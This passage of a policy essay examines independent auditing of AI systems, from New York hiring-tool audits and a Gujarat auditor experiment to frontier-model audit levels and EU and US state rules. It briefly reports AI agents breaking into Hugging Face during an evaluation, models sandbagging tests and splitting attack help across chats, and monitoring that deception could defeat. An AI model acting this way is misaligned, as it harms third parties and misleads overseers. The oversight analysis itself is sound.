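Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. But the department's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) includes plans for new consumer rules on hidden fees and subscriptions and no change to the rules on hiring tools, so employers will continue to decide whether they need an audit. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders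 a study of how such tools affect employees, which could provide better data.

### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

New York's rules require some independence. An auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer can choose the auditor and pay the fee. Davis and colleagues noted that many so-called AI audits have no independent oversight.

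The best experiment on whether the choice of auditor and the fee matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

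Nothing changed at the other factories, where auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just under the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements put the true share at 59%.

In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time reported more honestly in the treatment group, so the difference can't be due to honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

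Factories in the treatment group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, mostly because the worst polluters cleaned up. This is the result that matters to people who live near a factory, since accurate reports alone don't make the air cleaner.

The trial tested all these changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Perhaps the repeat measurements caused most of the improvement, and the auditors would have been nearly as honest if the factories had still paid them. A government that copies only the cheapest part may not get the same result.

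### What carries over to AI

AI certifiers face almost the same incentive, since AI makers also choose and pay them. The Gujarat auditors worked honestly in the treatment group, so they weren't unusually bad people, and there is no reason to think AI auditors are immune to the same pressure.

Repeat measurements may be easier for AI than for factory smoke, which will have changed by the time a technician returns a month later. The maker of an AI tool can keep an exact copy of the version the certifier tested, and a second laboratory can run that copy on 300 new CVs and count how many food hygiene certificates it misses.

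The second laboratory will not get exactly the same number. If the first found three misses in 300 and the second finds nine, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve even if both laboratories were honest, so a single discrepancy proves little. But if one certifier's results turn out too favourable in 18 of 20 re-checks, chance is not a plausible explanation.

Much of AI also lacks other conditions that Gujarat had. The law there set limits on pollution, and an instrument could measure whether a factory exceeded them. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no such limits, so re-checks are much better suited to product tests than to management system certificates.

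Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish heavy polluters, up to closing a plant, so factories had a reason to clean up once they expected honest reports. New York City has no similar power over a hiring tool with a bad impact ratio. If auditors there were more honest, their numbers would be more accurate, but employers might publish even fewer of them, or lower the tool's official weight in hiring decisions until the law no longer applied.

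Finally, random assignment requires enough qualified auditors. Most competent technicians can measure soot, but a specialist in face recognition may know little about skin cancer software. If only two certifiers can assess a system, assigning one at random still stops the maker from choosing the more lenient one, but doesn't help if both are lenient.

### Remedies for a paid auditor

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is about the developers of the most capable models, but most of the safeguards it proposes would suit any AI auditor. It recommends disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

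A *payment pool* is the most direct of these. Makers pay a fixed fee into a fund, and whoever runs the fund picks the certifier, so makers can neither choose their certifier nor negotiate the price. The EU AI Act lets providers choose their notified body, so the EU would have to amend the Act to use a pool there. A group of large buyers could start one for voluntary certificates without new legislation. The fee has to cover careful work, because an auditor with a guaranteed income and no re-checks has an incentive to finish quickly.

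*Rotation*, which forces a client to change auditors after some years, seems weaker. EU law already requires banks, insurers and listed companies to change their financial auditor, generally after ten years. Auditors who expect to be replaced have a reason to be careful, because a successor may catch what they missed. But if the client picks the successor, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. The new auditor also has to learn how the client's systems work, which is expensive in a field with few specialists. Ten years is also far too long for AI products, which may go through dozens of versions in that time.

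*Re-inspection* has the best evidence behind it. It was part of the successful package in Gujarat, and the Comptroller's second look at 32 companies in New York worked similarly. It also doesn't require redesigning the market. Makers can keep choosing and paying their certifiers, as long as someone else re-tests a random sample of certified products and the certifier loses something valuable when the results don't match. A regulator or accreditation body would have to pay for the tests, probably through a small levy on each certificate.

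A *public register* is cheap, but it has to list audits before their results are known. A list of successful certificates would reproduce the problem in New York, where job seekers mostly see good results. Medical researchers had the same problem with drug trials and began registering trials before the first patient took part, so that a missing result would be noticeable. If auditors had to register each AI audit before starting, the public in the earlier example would see that 100 employers had commissioned audits and only 21 had published them. A register can't reveal employers that never commission an audit, so New York would also have to narrow employers' discretion, for instance by requiring audits of every tool that ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer claims to give it.

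Liability gives certifiers a reason to be careful, but they usually pay damages only after an injured person has discovered the harm and proved the certifier's mistake, as the women with PIP breast implants had to do. Liability is therefore more useful for skin cancer software, where the harm eventually becomes visible, than for hiring tools, whose errors applicants seldom notice.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the board that has inspected the auditors of companies listed in the United States since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Some evidence suggests that such inspections work. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of these companies in countries that let the board's inspectors in with those in countries that kept them out. The auditors who faced possible inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls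 and more doubts about whether clients would survive, which suggests that they were more willing to deliver bad news. Their clients still paid them, so an oversight body may achieve part of what a payment pool would.

An AI version would need people who can repeat a technical test, and it would compete with AI companies and certifiers to hire them. It would also need power over certifiers. New York's experience suggests that a body that can investigate but prefers to wait for complaints will find few problems.

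### Does accreditation already solve the problem?

Certifiers can reply that most of these safeguards already exist. An accreditation body reviews their files, watches their auditors at work, and can suspend or withdraw their accreditation. ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes payment by the client as a potential threat to impartiality and requires certifiers to manage it. The rules also separate the audit from the certification decision and ban related consulting. A large certifier also has thousands of customers in other industries and would be foolish to risk its reputation over one hiring tool.

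This is a serious reply, and its last point is probably the strongest, because a certifier with 5,000 clients can afford to lose one. The point is less convincing for a small certifier that specialises in AI, or for any certifier whose client is a large technology company with dozens of products to certify.

The reply also assumes that the accreditation body would notice wrong certificates. If 5% of a certifier's certificates are wrong and the accreditation body examines the files for ten at random, there is a 60% chance that all ten are correct. Even if it picks a wrong one, the file may look fine, because the certifier records false test results on the same form as true ones. In Gujarat, by contrast, technicians went back to the factories and measured the smoke again.

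The auditors who reported 7% instead of 59% were licensed, and the certifier that approved PIP's quality system was officially designated, so official approval was not enough in either case. These cases don't prove that accredited AI certifiers are lenient, and nobody has published the data that could show whether they are. Accreditation bodies are well placed to collect that data. They could have another laboratory re-test a random sample of certified AI products each year, and publish how often its results agreed with the certifier's.

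## Can the most capable general-purpose models be audited or certified?

Product certification starts from an intended use. A second laboratory can re-test a hiring tool because both laboratories know what the tool is for. But the language model inside it may also write software for a bank and answer a patient's questions about a rash, and nobody could list all the uses of such a model, let alone test them.

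These models also change constantly. A company can alter a model's behaviour without changing the model itself, by rewriting its hidden instructions, loosening a filter or connecting it to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". As a result, a certificate might describe a system that no customer is still using a month later.

Some risks arise before there is a product to certify. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A check before sale would not have prevented this, because it happened during testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has said such incidents are likely to recur.

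There are also no agreed pass marks. Suppose a model answers a billion requests a day and gives dangerous help in one of every 100 million, or ten times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether the help is with picking a lock or growing a pathogen. It would take about 300 million random tests without a failure to show that the rate is no higher than this. A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call *sandbagging*, so a clean result doesn't prove that it lacks a dangerous ability.

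The EU AI Act does not require a notified body, certificate or CE marking for a general-purpose model on its own. An auditor can still check particular claims a company makes about its models, and the most detailed plan for doing so dates from January 2026.

### Auditing the company instead of one model

Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors proposed "frontier AI auditing" for companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify a company's claims about safety and security and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Several co-authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in the proposal. Not all the co-authors endorse every claim in the paper.

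The audits would cover four categories of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as using a model to carry out a cyberattack
- unintended behaviour, such as false medical information
- information security, including theft of a model or of users' data
- "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead. The company may run an internal version with fewer safeguards than the one the auditor saw. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. A model may refuse to plan an attack in one conversation but supply pieces of the plan across several conversations. And a company may guard its public service well but keep the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, on a poorly protected server. A thief could then run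 the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

Auditors would therefore look at the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so records of how the company used its chips can reveal a model it hasn't mentioned. On governance, auditors would check who can stop a release and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners.

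The proposal focuses on models whose weights the company does not release. If anyone can download a model, auditors who examine the developer learn little about the safeguards on other people's copies.

### One claim at four levels of assurance

An audit can last three weeks or several years, and readers of the report need to know which it was. The proposal defines four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) for this purpose. Suppose a company claims that "every version of our model in use, inside or outside the company, has working safeguards against helping to attack power grids". At each level, auditors could reach a different conclusion:

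| Level | Time and access | What auditors might conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions and a few internal documents | "In three weeks, we could not get the released system to help with such an attack." | Other systems, cleverer ways of asking, anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals, safety documents and staff | "The safeguards worked in the systems we sampled, and the company followed its release procedure for them." | Systems outside the sample, a sustained cover-up |
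| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, records and staff, with continuous monitoring | "We can see all major training runs and every version in use, and all of them have the safeguards." | Deception sophisticated enough to defeat the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on the chips themselves, surprise inspections, several independent teams | "The claim holds even if the company has been trying to deceive us." | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

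An auditor at the lowest level can disprove this claim by getting the released system to plan an attack. But the claim covers every version, so only an auditor at one of the two highest levels could confirm it. A narrower claim about one released system would be much easier to check.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1, which they considered the peak of current practice, as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They said AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

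One technical obstacle is accounting for computing power. Suppose a company's chips can perform 10^27 operations a year and its records account for 97% of them. The missing 3% is 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the training computation above which EU law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk". The gap might be ordinary downtime or the training of a secret model, and auditors would need records that the company can't falsify to find out which. AAL-3 also calls for thorough research into how the models work internally, which researchers still understand poorly. For AAL-4, auditors would have to check the chips for tampering, including by taking some apart.

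The organisational obstacles may take as long to remove. AAL-3 needs several accredited auditors on multi-year contracts, funding that doesn't come from the audited company, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but marked both dates as uncertain. The dates look optimistic, because someone would first have to set up the oversight body and find the funding.

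### What Europe requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate and protect those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Meta declined to sign it when it came out. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

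Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to appointing qualified independent evaluators in addition to doing their own tests. A provider can do without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception is understandable in a field with few specialists, but it means a shortage of evaluators leads to fewer outside checks. The Code sets no general pass mark, and an evaluation under it doesn't result in a certificate.

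The Code also requires checks inside the company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and "risk assurance". Someone at the company must therefore check colleagues' work, which is useful but is still first-party assessment.

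In autumn 2026, according to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent safety incidents, including how many there were, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Because the companies write the answers themselves, such a request is much weaker than an audit.

Three civil society groups, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, objected in an open letter that Uuk summarised that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and the Commission to be ready to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

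### What American states require

Illinois has gone further than the EU in requiring independent audits of the largest developers. It became the first state to do so when the governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The annual audits start on 1 January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. California and New York have similar laws on safety plans and incident reports but don't require audits.

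The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complies with the part of the law on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they manage catastrophic risks. Each developer defines its own thresholds for catastrophic risk in its framework. A company can therefore be found fully compliant with rules that are too lenient, as with the process clauses in European standards. An audit can still reveal that a company published a strict framework and ignored it.

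The developer must publish a summary of the report and a copy with any redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to see the full version, so the state might have trouble finding out if a company removed damaging findings by calling them trade secrets.

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for auditors. A state agency must work out by 1 January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to hire one, and designation is not a state endorsement of the models these organizations assess. A developer can pay its verifier, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm caused by the AI, an audit to a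 standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

A second California law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, says that unregistered auditors may not offer or conduct AI audits. AI auditors in California must therefore register, but they can choose whether to seek the designation, and developers can still choose whether to have an audit.

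This may change in California, where Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On 18 November the state released next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). These plans don't yet oblige any developer to hire a verifier.

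Other places are at earlier stages. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study, due on 1 November 2026, of whether the state should license verifiers. Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for such schemes. A draft federal bill would have the US government license verifiers and require large developers to hire them, according to DLA Piper. Fathom welcomed the introduction of another verification bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

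### What evaluators do already

Most outside checks of these models still depend on the developers' cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outsiders can find problems a company has missed.

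Neither institute issues certificates. If an institute finds that a model can break into a hardened network, the public learns of the danger, but the developer usually decides what to do about it. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to set up an AI security institute as well, and the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, welcomed the decision.

Private evaluators such as METR do similar work under individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may also worry that it won't be invited back.

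### The TÜV association's case for compulsory tests

In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband called for compulsory tests of the most capable models before they go on the market. Authorities could run the tests, as could independent testing organisations with a public commission. *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, the association's white paper with TÜV AI.Lab, also calls for an internationally binding safety framework and for testing expertise. *Frontier-KI*, a summary in the trade magazine "manage it", adds that testers would examine models during development, before release and in use, and that specialists would assess AI in settings such as factories and power supply.

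The best argument for a legal duty to give evaluators access is that voluntary access is least reliable when it matters most. A company that suspects its new model is dangerous, and knows a competitor is about to release one, has a strong reason to keep evaluators out or give them only a few days. A legal duty would apply to both companies, so the more careful one wouldn't lose customers by waiting. A public commission would also stop the developer from choosing a lenient tester.

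The TÜV companies sell testing, so they would gain from a law requiring it. Their record is also flawed, since TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of the breast implant maker PIP. A stronger objection is that the tests have no pass marks. A lift inspector can close a lift because a rule limits how worn a cable may be, but no comparable rule limits how much help a model may give with a cyberattack. A law could begin by requiring the tests and the publication of their main results, and let an authority decide in serious cases whether to block a release. That decision would be partly political, and it would be better to admit this than to present it as a technical finding.

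The case for a binding international framework is that a model developed in California can cause harm in Europe before anyone sells it there. The usual reply is that the United States and China won't agree to one. Compliance would also be hard to verify. A country that suspected another of cheating would want something like AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues had in mind for verifying a US-Chinese agreement, but nobody can yet provide it. An agreement to report serious incidents and share test methods would need much less verification and could come first.

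### Secrets and speed

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. The weights of a leading model are very valuable and fit on ordinary storage devices, and at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen. An auditor who works for several competitors could carry ideas from one to another, even by accident. Cooley also warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. The annual audit requirement was still contentious among some industry groups when the Illinois bill passed, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*.

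Companies in other industries routinely share secrets with auditors. An AI company could have auditors work on its premises and its computers, and split the most sensitive material so that each person sees only part of it. Software can also let an evaluator test a model without copying it, while keeping the tests secret from the developer. Anthropic and the British institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use, so it is still unproven for the largest models. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

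Fear of lawsuits is a weaker reason to keep auditors out. An audit report is most useful as evidence against a company that knew about a problem and did nothing, and people harmed by that company should be able to use the report.

Speed is a more serious problem. If an audit takes four months and the company releases a new model every two, the report will describe a model that is two releases old. Under the proposal, auditors would check different things at different intervals. They might review governance once or twice a year, examine each major release or incident when it happens, and monitor the system's day-to-day behaviour automatically. A conclusion would lapse as soon as one of its assumptions stopped being true. Auditors would not have to start again with every model, but a thorough check of a new release would still take time, and the company would have to wait for it or release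 the model before it was finished.

A shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Brundage and colleagues estimated, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. For the smallest company that Illinois covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

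### Would early certificates reassure people too soon?

The opposite worry is that audits will come too early and be too easy to pass. At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. If the company then advertises that it has "passed an independent safety audit", few customers will ask how long the audit took or which versions it covered. The Swiss survey of AI labels found that a label raised trust in systems that didn't exist. Politicians might also worry less, and companies could get used to an easy audit and resist a stricter one later. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise".

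Waiting for perfect methods has drawbacks too. Companies already publish their own accounts of how safe their models are, and without outside audits the public would have only those to rely on. Auditors also need practice, and even a weak audit is useful if it finds a real fault. Tests by government institutes have led to repairs, although their methods are far from complete.

The main danger is issuing a seal based on a limited audit. No standard yet lets anyone certify that one of these models is safe in general, so a seal would suggest more than the auditors know. Auditors could instead issue a dated report that states the assurance level, the versions they examined, what they were not allowed to see, and which changes would mean the conclusions no longer apply.

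The maker of the hiring tool could use such a report to check that the language model it rents is the version the auditors examined. It would still have to run its own tests on Polish CVs, because an audit focused on cyberattacks and stolen weights is unlikely to test how the model handles hygiene certificates.
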